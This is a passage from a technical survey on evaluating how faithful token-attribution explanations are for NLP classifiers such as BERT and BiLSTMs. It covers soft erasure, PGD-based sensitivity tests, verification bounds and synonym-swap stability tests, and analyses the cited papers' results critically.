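The formulas appear here in simplified form, for a model that is more confident on the text than on an empty input. High values are now good for both. NS equals the NSR of *ICE*, which is 79% for "gorgeous" and "seductive" under deletion, unless the rationale alone scores higher than the full text. The normalisation makes models easier to compare, but it resolves neither of the two objections. It divides every attribution method's score on a given text by the same number, so the ranking of the methods stays the same, apart from ties created by the cutoff at zero. It also introduces another unfamiliar input, the empty text, and becomes unstable when the model is barely more confident on the real text than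 on the empty one. If those confidences are 0.52 and 0.50, a difference of 0.01 before normalisation becomes 50 percentage points after it.

Zhao and Aletras start from a different complaint, that comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all words in the rationale alike. If two methods select the same two words, they get the same result even if one considers the words equally important and the other puts nearly all the weight on the first. Their solution, soft erasure, leaves every word in place and sets some of the entries of its embedding to zero:

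$$e'(x_i) = e(x_i) \odot b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is a random list of zeros and ones, and $q_i$ is the probability that an entry is kept. If $a_i$ is the importance score of token $i$, soft comprehensiveness uses $q_i = 1 - a_i$ and soft sufficiency uses $q_i = a_i$. For example, if "tedious" has a score of 0.7 and its embedding has 768 entries, soft comprehensiveness erases about 538 of them and soft sufficiency keeps about 538. Both metrics use every token's score, so they don't require choosing a rationale length.

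Across five attribution methods and four datasets, soft comprehensiveness scored the real explanation above a random one in 52.9% of comparisons, against 39.4% for the normalised version that removes whole words. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. These are clear improvements from a low base, since chance would give 50%. The change also affected how the methods ranked, and DeepLIFT scored above random most often under soft comprehensiveness but second least often under ordinary comprehensiveness.

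Zhao and Aletras present soft erasure as more robust to unfamiliar inputs because no word disappears entirely, but ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for embeddings with two thirds of their entries missing either. The method also needs importance scores that can serve as probabilities, which many attribution methods don't return. The score of −0.1 for "sometimes" first has to be converted to a number between 0 and 1, and the conversion affects the result. For instance, halving all the scores would leave the words' relative importance unchanged, but soft comprehensiveness would then erase half as many entries and the model's score would probably fall less.

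## Sensitivity: how small a change to the important tokens alters the prediction

A sensitivity test shifts the embeddings of the important tokens in the direction that harms the prediction most, and measures how far they have to move before the model predicts a different class. Soft erasure instead discards a random part of each embedding. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) developed this kind of sensitivity test, mainly for images, and Yin and colleagues adapted it to text.

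### Changing only some of the features

Hsieh and colleagues wanted a test that needs no reference value, which is the value that replaces a removed feature. In images this value is often black, so removing a pixel that is already black changes nothing. They prove that such a pixel cannot affect a removal score, however much the model relies on it, and warn that explanations tuned to removal scores often leave out dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog. In text, the same problem would arise for a token whose embedding is close to that of its replacement.

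Their own test rests on two assumptions. If we hold the important features fixed, changes to the other features should have little influence on the prediction. If we change only the important features, even small changes should easily overturn it. Both assumptions concern the same quantity, the smallest change within a set of features $S$ that alters the predicted class $y$:

$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ and } \ \delta_{\bar S} = 0$$

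Here $f(x)$ is the class the model predicts, $\delta$ is the change to the input, and $\bar S$ contains the features outside $S$, which must stay fixed. For a good explanation, $\epsilon^*$ should be low when $S$ contains the important features and high when $S$ contains all the others.

Hsieh and colleagues tried both versions on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. It sorted texts from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics with 71% accuracy. They used the five words that each method ranked highest. Their own method, Greedy-AS, builds a rationale step by step. At each step, it adds the features that should lower $\epsilon^*$ most (or raise it most, for the second version) when combined with random sets of other features.

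| Method | Only important words change (lower is better) | Only other words change (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 2.41 | 2.13 |
| Gradient | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.14 | 1.86 |
| Leave-one-out | 4.04 | 1.74 |
| Random | 7.64 | 1.71 |

The two versions rank these methods in the same order, but the second barely distinguishes leave-one-out from a random choice of words. This makes sense for text, because an attacker barred from changing five words can still change all the others. Yin and colleagues adopted only the first version, so their sensitivity test is a counterpart to comprehensiveness, and they have no counterpart to sufficiency.

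The random combinations in Greedy-AS are essential, evidently because pixels that seem to have little effect individually can change a prediction together. On handwritten digits, when only the important pixels could change, Greedy-AS scored 82.81. A simpler method that judged each remaining pixel on its own scored 171.56, close to the 193.75 of a random ranking.

### From a ranking to a single number

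Yin and colleagues apply the test to token embeddings. Let $r_k$ be the rationale made up of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Then

$$\epsilon_{r_k} = \min \lVert \delta_{r_k} \rVert_F \quad \text{such that} \quad f\bigl(e(x) + \delta_{r_k}\bigr) \neq y$$

where $\delta_{r_k}$ is a matrix of the same size as $e(x)$ that is zero for every token outside the rationale. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Moving one token's embedding by 0.3 and another's by 0.4 gives a norm of 0.5.

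Finding this minimum exactly is not feasible for modern networks, so Yin and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the input. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the top 10% of tokens in the attribution. In an SST-2 sentence of average length, about 19 tokens, this means two tokens.
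2. Choose a radius and run PGD on those tokens' embeddings alone. Each iteration moves them against the gradient of the predicted class's score, with a step size of 1.0, and pulls them back if the total change exceeds the radius. The attack runs for 100 iterations.
3. If the predicted class has changed, try a smaller radius, and if not, a larger one. This binary search closes in on the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds.
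4. Repeat for the top 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, plot the five radii against the size of the rationale, and take the area under the curve.

An explanation with a smaller area under the curve counts as more faithful. The true minimum radius cannot increase as the rationale grows, because the attacker can leave any added token unchanged. The curve should therefore fall from left to right, and the smallest rationales contribute most to the area.

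### The exact answer for a linear score

For a linear model, we can calculate the minimum without an attack. Suppose there are two classes, and the model prefers the predicted one as long as

$$g(e(x)) = b + \sum_i w_i^{\top} e(x_i)$$

is positive. Here $w_i$ is the vector of weights on token $i$'s embedding. On the text in question $g$ equals $m > 0$, the margin by which the predicted class wins. A change $\delta$ restricted to the rationale $r$ alters $g$ by $\sum_{i \in r} w_i^{\top}\delta_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum cannot fall below $-\lVert w_r \rVert\,\lVert \delta \rVert_F$, where $\lVert w_r \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i\in r}\lVert w_i\rVert^2}$. To bring $g$ down to zero, the change therefore has to satisfy

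$$\lVert \delta \rVert_F \;\ge\; \frac{m}{\lVert w_r \rVert}$$

The choice $\delta_i = -m\,w_i / \lVert w_r\rVert^2$ reaches exactly this value and puts the text on the boundary between the classes, so

$$\epsilon_r = \frac{m}{\lVert w_r \rVert}$$

Suppose the margin is 6 and the weight vectors of "tedious" and "sometimes" have lengths 3 and 4. Flipping the prediction takes a change of 2 to "tedious" alone, 1.5 to "sometimes" alone, or a combined change of 1.2 to both.

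The margin is the same for every attribution method, so the best rationale of $k$ tokens consists of the $k$ tokens with the longest weight vectors. VaGrad ranks tokens by the length of the gradient, which here is the length of $w_i$ times a factor shared by all tokens. VaGrad is therefore optimal on a linear model under this test. GradInp ranks tokens by $w_i^{\top}e(x_i)$ and can produce a different order, because the formula for $\epsilon_r$ does not involve the embeddings themselves. A token that currently adds nothing to the score can still be the most important one under this test if its weight vector is the longest.

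In this formula, doubling the margin doubles $\epsilon_r$, so texts on which the model is very confident weigh more in an average than borderline ones.

### What counts as important

Yin and colleagues illustrate how sensitivity differs from removal with a review that BERT classifies as positive although it contains the word "hate". Deleting "hate" barely affects the prediction, since the word counted against it. Changing the word adversarially, for instance towards an even more negative verb, might turn the prediction negative. A method that names "hate" as important therefore scores better on sensitivity but not on comprehensiveness. In the linear formula, the length of $w_i$ is the same whether the token currently supports or opposes the prediction.

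Hsieh and colleagues had found the same effect in images of digits. A classifier recognises a 7 partly because certain pixels are black, since filling them in would turn the digit into a 9. They call such features "pertinent negatives" and consider finding them an advantage of their test. This is reasonable if the user wants to know what could overturn a decision, but an explanation that highlights "hate" for a positive review could mislead a user who wants to know what supported the decision.

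The second example from Yin and colleagues is a sentence classified as negative, in which "not" and "hold" together express the criticism. Sensitivity rates both words as important, but comprehensiveness ranks "hold" below "will". Yin and colleagues explain that removing a word also breaks its interaction with the words around it, so a removal test can underestimate the importance of those words. Small changes to embeddings keep both the sentence and the interaction intact. However, Yin and colleagues prefer the sensitivity result because it matches what "one expects", which is an argument from plausibility. The example does not show that BERT relied on "hold" more than on "will".

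Hsieh and colleagues argue that an explanation that does well on their test should also do well on removal tests, because an adversarial change is the worst case of any change, including removal. This holds only for changes of the same size. If no change within a radius of 0.5 can overturn a prediction, a deletion that moves an embedding by 1.4 still might. The "hate" example shows that the connection can also fail in the other direction, since a word can be easy to exploit even if removing it makes little difference.

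### Where the measurement can go wrong

PGD gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the prediction. If it finds one of size 0.7, the true minimum is 0.7 or less. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) points out that a successful change within a given size may exist even if PGD finds none. A loose bound can reverse the ranking of two rationales. Suppose the true minima are 0.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second, but PGD finds 0.7 and 0.6. The second rationale then gets the better score, although the first has the smaller true minimum.

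Verification methods give a lower bound on the minimum change. They bound the model's output for every possible change within a radius, so they can prove that no change within that radius alters the prediction. With both upper and lower bounds, a researcher could rank two explanation methods with certainty whenever their ranges don't overlap. Hsieh and colleagues considered verification but used only PGD, because verification is very slow and its lower bounds are often far from the true minimum on normally trained networks.

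The perturbed embeddings are also unlike anything the model has seen. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, each a single point in a 768-dimensional space. PGD moves "hate" to a point that almost certainly corresponds to no word, and nothing steers it towards a more negative verb. Yin and colleagues introduced sensitivity partly because removal creates unfamiliar inputs. Their test keeps the sentence complete, but Hase and colleagues object that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends on chance factors in training, and that objection seems to apply here too.

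Features that are vulnerable to attack also may not be important. On photographs, SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features, beat Greedy-AS in a deletion test. Hsieh and colleagues suspected that SHAP had found "adversarial artifacts", features that are vulnerable to changes but meaningless. But their own criterion rewards vulnerability by design. They argue that the regions Greedy-AS selects may still be meaningful, but they support this with pictures, which again means judging by plausibility.

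Finally, raw sensitivity scores cannot be compared between models, because they depend on the scale of each model's embeddings. If someone doubled every embedding in a model and halved the weights that first multiply them, its predictions would stay the same but every $\epsilon$ would double. So the random-ranking scores on SST-2, 0.853 for BERT and 5.394 for a BiLSTM, do not show that BERT is six times easier to attack. Dividing by the score of a random ranking removes the effect of scale, and VaGrad's sensitivity is then 64% of random for both models. Yin and colleagues report the raw values, which are suitable for comparing methods on one model and dataset.

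### Other measures called sensitivity

In an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, the word has a different meaning. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the max-sensitivity of an explanation method $\Phi$ as

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}} = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(f, x') - \Phi(f, x) \rVert$$

This is the largest change in the *explanation* when the input moves by at most $r$. Yin and colleagues instead measure how far the important tokens must move to change the *prediction*. The two are easy to confuse because lower is better for both.

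A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On digits, Yeh and colleagues measured a max-sensitivity of 0.86 for the plain gradient, the worst in their comparison of local methods. Hsieh and colleagues also tested digits, on a different network, and the plain gradient needed the third-smallest perturbation of nine methods to change the prediction. The gradient seems good at finding features that are easy to exploit, even though its scores vary a lot between neighbouring inputs.

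Max-sensitivity also gives the best possible score, zero, to a method that returns the same scores for every input and so explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues therefore pair it with infidelity, which compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change. They showed that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can lower both. For gradient explanations on digit images, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. A constant explanation would have no advantage in the test by Yin and colleagues, because it does not identify which tokens the attacker should change.

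*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses "sensitivity" for the average standard deviation of each token's score when random noise disturbs the embeddings, which is close to Yeh and colleagues' usage. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) uses "adversarial sensitivity" for how an explanation responds when an attack has changed the model's decision, in which case the explanation should change too. Ancona and colleagues use "sensitivity-n" for the requirement that the scores of any $n$ features add up to the change in output from removing them together.

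### Explanations built from attacks and bounds

Existing attribution methods did not do well on both sensitivity and stability, so Yin and colleagues designed three new ones. Two of them use PGD to produce the explanation. Starting from $e^{(0)} = e(x)$, they repeat

$$e^{(j)} = \mathcal{P}\Bigl(e^{(j-1)} - \alpha\,\nabla s_y\bigl(e^{(j-1)}\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad j = 1, \dots, t$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{P}$ pulls the result back if it has moved too far from the original. The attack lowers the model's score for the predicted class, and the distance that each token has travelled indicates its importance:

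$$\text{VaPGD}_i = \bigl\lVert e^{(t)}_i - e(x_i) \bigr\rVert_2, \qquad \text{PGDInp}_i = \bigl(e(x_i) - e^{(t)}_i\bigr)^{\top} e(x_i)$$

With a single step, VaPGD ranks the tokens exactly as VaGrad does, and PGDInp ranks them as GradInp does. This is because $e(x_i) - e^{(1)}_i$ is the gradient at token $i$ multiplied by $\alpha$, and by a further factor if $\mathcal{P}$ shortens the whole step, and the multiplier is the same for every token.

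With more steps, as long as $\mathcal{P}$ has no effect, the total displacement is $\alpha$ times the sum of the gradients along the route. This makes PGDInp similar to integrated gradients, except that its route stays near the text and follows the steepest fall in the score instead of a straight line to a baseline. Yin and colleagues argue that the long line to the baseline makes integrated gradients miss the local behaviour that a sensitivity test measures.

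Unlike the attack in the test, VaPGD and PGDInp change all tokens at once, use a fixed maximum distance, and don't have to alter the prediction. Yin and colleagues ran 50 iterations and chose the maximum distance from 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.2 according to performance on 50 development examples.

The third method, Certify, uses verification in place of an attack. It encloses the model's score between two linear functions that hold for every $e(x')$ within a distance $\delta$ of the original embeddings:

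$$\sum_i \underline{W}_i^{\top} e(x'_i) + \underline{b} \;\le\; s_y(e(x')) \;\le\; \sum_i \overline{W}_i^{\top} e(x'_i) + \overline{b}$$

To find them, an algorithm first calculates the range of values that each unit inside the network can take, and then works backwards from the output to combine these ranges into two linear functions. The importance of token $i$ is

$$\text{Certify}_i = \underline{W}_i^{\top} e(x_i)$$

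Certify is GradInp with the gradient replaced by the slope of the lower bound. For example, the function $1 - e^{-5x}$ has a gradient of only 0.034 at $x = 1$. Between 0.5 and 1.5, its tightest linear lower bound is the straight line joining its endpoints, which has a slope of 0.082. Certify would use this larger slope, which reflects the function's steeper part. As the interval shrinks, the slope approaches the gradient, and Certify becomes GradInp.

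Yin and colleagues ran Certify on the BiLSTM, where it scored close to GradInp, but not on BERT, because certification methods at the time did not scale to deep Transformer models. The bounds for each layer have to allow for everything the previous layer might produce, so the uncertainty grows with depth, and very loose bounds give little information about individual tokens. Fel and colleagues measured the effect of loose bounds with EVA, an attribution method for images that also uses verification. On images of digits, EVA's score for how well importance scores match changes in the output was 0.222 with the loosest bounds and 0.428 with the tightest. For a large image network, they estimated the bounds up to a late layer by sampling and certified only the rest, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

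### "A very funny movie"

Yin and colleagues also claim that their methods avoid gradient saturation, where the slope at the input is almost zero although the input matters. They support this with an SST-2 example, "A very funny movie." (They published exponentials of the GradInp and PGDInp scores, which the table converts back.)

| Method | Comprehensiveness | A | very | funny | movie | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
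| GradInp | 0.33 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PGDInp | 0.90 | −0.004 | 0.009 | 0.054 | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| VaGrad | 0.54 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| VaPGD | 0.67 | 0.072 | 0.124 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 0.079 |

The gradient methods give scores near zero, while both PGD methods clearly rank "funny" first. PGD can leave a flat region because it recomputes the gradient after every step. For example, the slope of $1 - e^{-5x}$ is about twelve times as steep at $x = 0.5$ as at $x = 1$.

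But small gradients don't fully explain GradInp's poor result. The score $s_y$ is a probability $p$, and with two classes its gradient is the gradient of the margin multiplied by $p(1-p)$. For a confident prediction of 0.999, that factor is about 0.001. It shrinks every token's score by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same, and comprehensiveness depends only on the ranking. Yin and colleagues suspect that GradInp ranks tokens badly because it uses a dot product, in which positive and negative entries can cancel out, whereas the length used by VaGrad cannot cancel. They call this a hypothesis that needs more work. Saturation inside the network is another possibility, since it can affect some tokens more than others.

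It's also unclear how PGD escaped. The published formula multiplies the raw gradient by a step size of at most 0.44. If the gradient had stayed near 0.001, 50 steps would have moved "funny" by a few hundredths, but it moved by 0.399. Either the gradient grew quickly, or the code rescales each step to a fixed length, as many implementations of PGD do.

The two PGD methods both rank "funny" first, but PGDInp ranks "very" second and "movie" third, while VaPGD reverses them. Since the test removes at most half of the five tokens, only this swap can explain the difference between 0.90 and 0.67. A single short sentence can illustrate saturation, but it gives little evidence of how often saturation occurs.

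### Does a PGD-based explanation have an advantage on a PGD-based test?

VaPGD has the best sensitivity score on all three text classification datasets, for both BERT and the BiLSTM. The test also uses PGD, so this result could partly reflect the similarity between method and test. Ju and colleagues found such an effect for methods and tests that remove words in the same way.

On digits, Greedy-AS needed a smaller perturbation (0.061) than EVA (0.069), although EVA did better on the other three measures. Fel and colleagues attribute the difference to bias, because Greedy-AS and the test use the same PGD attack. If PGD has trouble finding a successful change for some set of pixels, Greedy-AS will not select that set and the test will give it a poor score, even if a small successful change exists.

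They did not repeat the test with a different attack, so other explanations remain possible. Greedy-AS directly minimises the quantity the test measures, so it would have an advantage over EVA even if both used a perfect search. Fel and colleagues prove that EVA also eventually finds the optimal set of pixels, but only under certain assumptions and not necessarily for the smallest sets. A version of EVA that uses random sampling, without PGD or verification, scored 0.067, slightly better than EVA, so a method can come close to Greedy-AS on this test without using PGD.

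Fel and colleagues did not test VaPGD, so extending the argument to it is an inference. VaPGD could benefit from sharing PGD's blind spots, so that the explanation and the test both miss the same weaknesses. It could also benefit because it looks for tokens through which a small change lowers the score, which is nearly what the test measures. VaGrad helps separate these two possibilities because it takes no PGD steps and so cannot share blind spots that arise during the search. On SST-2 with BERT, its sensitivity was 0.546, against 0.542 for VaPGD and 0.853 for random rankings. A method that computes a single gradient can therefore achieve almost all of VaPGD's lead over random. This fits the linear case, where ranking by gradient length is optimal by definition.

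PGDInp may have gained more from the repeated steps. With BERT on SST-2, it scored 0.560, while GradInp scored 0.814. The improvement could come from escaping saturation, from sharing PGD's blind spots, or from both, and the published results don't show which. The tuning could also have helped. Yin and colleagues don't say which criterion they used to choose the maximum distance on the 50 development examples. If it was sensitivity, they tuned VaPGD and PGDInp to the test itself. They also tuned LIME on development examples, but not the other established methods.

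Hsieh and colleagues designed Greedy-AS for their own robustness criteria, so they conceded that its success on them "might not be surprising" and used removal tests as independent evidence. Greedy-AS had the best deletion score on Yahoo! Answers, 1.56 against 2.07 for the next-best methods, and it also did best on digits. Fel and colleagues later compared nine methods on digits and found that Greedy-AS had the worst deletion score. They used a different network and scored blocks of the image instead of single pixels, so their result doesn't strictly contradict the earlier one, but the difference makes it doubtful that success on the robustness criteria carries over to removal tests.

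*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that when criteria rank the same explanations differently, the choice of criterion partly determines which explanation ranks best. A different attack would remove only the part of VaPGD's advantage that comes from small perturbations PGD misses. Researchers could check for this on the BiLSTM, where verification is feasible, by computing certified lower bounds on the perturbation needed to change the prediction for rationales from VaPGD and its competitors. If the bounds are tight enough and VaPGD's rationales still need the smallest perturbation, VaPGD does find the tokens that are easiest to exploit. No improvement in the attack could show whether the model also relied on those tokens.

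## Stability: whether similar inputs get similar explanations

A stability test compares two explanations from the same method, one for the original text and one for a slightly altered text that the model scores about the same. Under the prediction assumption, if the two explanations differ a lot, at least one of them must be wrong. The test doesn't check whether the top-ranked tokens are the right ones.

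The idea came from work on images and tables of numbers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much an explanation changes relative to how far the input moves:

$$L(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \Phi(f,x') - \Phi(f,x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

A lower $L$ means a more stable method. The max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues is the same measure without the division by the distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no acceptable value for $L$ and only compared methods with one another. They also warned that the definition might not suit discrete inputs such as words.

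Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) turned the idea into an attack on image explanations by searching for small changes to the pixels that keep the predicted label but produce a very different explanation. Their search follows the gradient of the explanation, so it can't be used on methods such as LIME that have no such gradient. Ding and Koehn applied the idea to language in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021). They wrote pairs of similar inputs by hand, which takes a lot of time. Yin and colleagues automated this step.

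### Searching for a contrast example

Yin and colleagues call the altered text a contrast example. Among all texts $\tilde x$ that differ from $x$ in a few synonyms, they look for the one whose token ranking differs most from the original ranking. If $R(x)$ is the ranking for $x$ and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, the problem is

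$$\min_{\tilde x}\; \rho\bigl(R(x), R(\tilde x)\bigr) \quad \text{such that} \quad \bigl|s_y(e(x)) - s_y(e(\tilde x))\bigr| \le \tau \ \text{ and } \ \lVert x - \tilde x\rVert_0 \le K$$

The last condition limits the number of swapped tokens to $K = 4$. The limit $\tau$ on the change in the model's score is 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for the BiLSTM. Trying every combination of synonyms would take too long, so the search is greedy:

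1. Explain the original text and rank its tokens.
2. Collect synonyms for each token from its nearest neighbours among GloVe word vectors. These vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together, which includes opposites such as "good" and "bad", so a procedure called counter-fitting filters out the antonyms.
3. Start with the highest-ranked token. Try each of its synonyms, explain each resulting text, and keep the synonym that changes the ranking most.
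4. Go on to the next token in the ranking, and stop after four swaps or when the model's score has changed by more than $\tau$.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the original ranking and the final one.

The method's stability is the average correlation over 200 test texts. A greedy search can miss the worst contrast example, so the reported stability is an upper bound on the true minimum, as with PGD in the sensitivity test.

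The limit on the score is less strict than it looks. It allows a probability of 0.55 to fall to 0.45, which reverses a two-class prediction. It also allows a fall from 0.999 to 0.9, which cuts the odds in favour of the predicted class from 999:1 to 9:1.

### The correlation on a five-token sentence

Take VaPGD's ranking of "A very funny movie." and suppose that swapping "funny" for "amusing" changed it as follows.

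| | A | very | funny → amusing | movie | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rank | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Rank after the swap | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For $n$ tokens without ties, and with $d_i$ for the difference between token $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

Spearman's correlation gives every rank equal weight. Swapping only the top two tokens gives a $\rho$ of 0.9, and so does swapping only the bottom two. Someone who reads just the most important words would notice the first swap but not the second.

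Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, therefore prefer rank-biased overlap. This compares the top word of both lists, then the top two, the top three and so on, and gives each comparison less weight than the one before:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

Here $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ words of the two lists, and $p$ between 0 and 1 controls how quickly the weights shrink. With $p = 0.8$, and treating the overlap as complete from depth five on, swapping the top two of five words gives 0.80, while swapping the bottom two gives 0.97. Rank-biased overlap can also compare lists that contain different words, which Spearman's formula can't do unless someone first matches the differing words, such as "amusing" with "funny".

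### Why random explanations score below zero

Two unrelated rankings have an average correlation of zero, but Yin and colleagues report correlations between −0.24 and −0.39 for an explainer that assigns scores at random. The correlations are negative because the random explainer produces a new ranking for every candidate text, and the search keeps the candidate whose ranking differs most from the original.

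We can use the random explainer's scores to estimate how many independent candidates the search effectively chose from. The correlation between two random rankings of $n$ tokens has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.23 for an SST-2 sentence of average length. The random explainer's score of −0.343 for BERT on SST-2 is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations below zero, about what we would expect from the lowest of eight or nine independent draws. The same calculation gives nearly 60 draws for AG News and about 200 for Yelp, where reviews average 120 tokens. Longer texts presumably have more words that can be swapped before the model's score moves too far. If so, the search is harsher on some datasets than on others, and stability scores from different datasets are not comparable.

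As with max-sensitivity, an explainer that ignores the model can get a perfect stability score, for example by always ranking tokens from left to right. High stability is therefore informative only for a method that has done well on another test.

### What the contrast examples look like

Yin and colleagues published eight contrast examples:

| Method, model and dataset | Swaps | Change in score | Correlation |
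|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, BERT, AG News | agreed → agree, general → comprehensive, billion → trillion | 0.00 | 0.317 |
| VaPGD, BERT, SST-2 | film → films, seeing → staring, all → entirety | 0.00 | 0.346 |
| LIME, BiLSTM, SST-2 | nearly → almost, movie → cinematography, see → seeing | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| PGD-based, BiLSTM, Yelp | always → repeatedly, looking → seeking, willing → loan | 0.00 | 0.530 |
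| Certify, BiLSTM, Yelp | had → took, appointment → appoints, next → impending | 0.01 | 0.633 |
| Integrated gradients, BERT, SST-2 | some → certain, work → collaborate, prizes → awards | 0.15 | 0.645 |
| Occlusion, BERT, AG News | turmoil → disorder, world → planet, market → trade | 0.08 | 0.689 |
| VaGrad, BERT, AG News | barrel → canon, threat → menace | 0.12 | 0.970 |

A few of these are real synonyms, such as "prizes" and "awards", but many are not. In the DeepLIFT example, "general motors" became "comprehensive motors" and a sum of money became a thousand times larger. Others are ungrammatical, as in "certain of their best collaborate". The word lists don't account for context, so they treat "general" as an adjective even when it is part of a company's name.

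Two of the BERT examples have changes of 0.15 and 0.12, above the stated limit of 0.1. This may be because the search, as described, ends when the score has changed by more than the limit. If it doesn't undo the last swap, the final text will be just over the limit.

Yin and colleagues' definition allows the meaning to change, since the two texts only have to be similar to the model, and BERT's score for the General Motors story didn't change at all. But BERT may have reached the same score from different words, in which case the explanation should have changed. Its task was to separate business news from world news, and the company's name is a plausible cue for business, as are "corp." and "joint venture", which were still there. The broken grammar is a separate problem. Yin and colleagues wanted almost natural texts, partly to avoid the unfamiliar inputs of removal tests, and "well worth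 staring" is unlikely to resemble much in the training data.

### Attacks that only preserve the label

Other text-based tests let the model's score change freely as long as the predicted label stays the same. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced ExplainFooler, which attacks integrated gradients and LIME. It ranks the words by leave-one-out, then replaces them one at a time, choosing each replacement from up to 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors. Each replacement must be the same part of speech, and the sentence must stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a separate model. Of the candidates that keep the label, the attack picks the one that moves the importance scores furthest from the original scores.

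The table gives average Spearman correlations for integrated gradients on 500 sentences from SST-2. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and the other model is a BERT trained to withstand synonym attacks on its predictions. For the "random" columns, Sinha and colleagues chose randomly from the permitted candidates.

| Words changed | DistilBERT, attack | DistilBERT, random | Hardened BERT, attack | Hardened BERT, random |
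|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

More than half of the drop happens without any attack. For DistilBERT, randomly swapping up to a tenth of the words lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.80, and the attack lowers it by another 0.15. Sinha and colleagues also set negative correlations to zero before averaging, so the true averages could be lower but not higher.

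One of their examples is "a sometimes tedious film", which becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stays negative, but DistilBERT's confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.97, 0.86 and 0.57 as the three words change. Yin and colleagues' limit of 0.1 would have ruled out the second swap. Falling confidence isn't the only reason explanations change, though. On SST-2, RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 through four swaps, but the correlation between its explanations still fell from 0.64 to 0.42 as more words changed. The swapped texts are also less fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was about 286 for DistilBERT, compared with 131 for the original sentences.

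In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues attacked five explanation methods on BERT and a BiLSTM, using 500 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words. They took substitute words from OpenHowNet, a dictionary that breaks each word into units of meaning. "Writer" consists of "human", "compile" and "literature", so "author" or "poet" can replace it. They fixed the number of swaps at one, two or three and chose the substitutes that changed the explanation most. Their version of SmoothGrad averages GradInp over several copies of the text with random noise added to the embeddings. Their "vanilla gradient" is GradInp, not VaGrad.

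| Method | BERT, SST-2, one swap | BERT, SST-2, three swaps | BERT, IMDB, one swap | BiLSTM, SST-2, one swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| GradInp | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The methods ranked in the same order for both models and both datasets, apart from a few ties. The ranking also held when substitutions were made in random order and, in a separate check, with a different dictionary. Yang and colleagues conclude that methods which perturb the input are more stable than gradient methods, but their results only partly support this, because integrated gradients, a gradient method, was more stable than leave-one-out, which perturbs the input.

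They also asked four postgraduates to rate how well the altered texts kept their meaning, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For BERT on SST-2, the average ratings were about 2.7 after one swap and 2.1 to 2.2 after three. Yang and colleagues say that the meaning stayed the same. This is reasonable for one swap but somewhat overstated for three, so the one-swap results are better evidence. One swap is enough to show clear differences between the methods on BERT, but the differences on the BiLSTM are small.

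### How much of LIME's instability comes from LIME

Yang and colleagues found LIME the most stable of their five methods, whereas Yin and colleagues found it the least stable of the real methods in five of their six combinations of model and dataset. A likely reason for the disagreement is the number of masked copies that LIME uses to fit its linear model. LIME draws these copies at random, so two runs on the same text give different scores, and they differ more with fewer copies.

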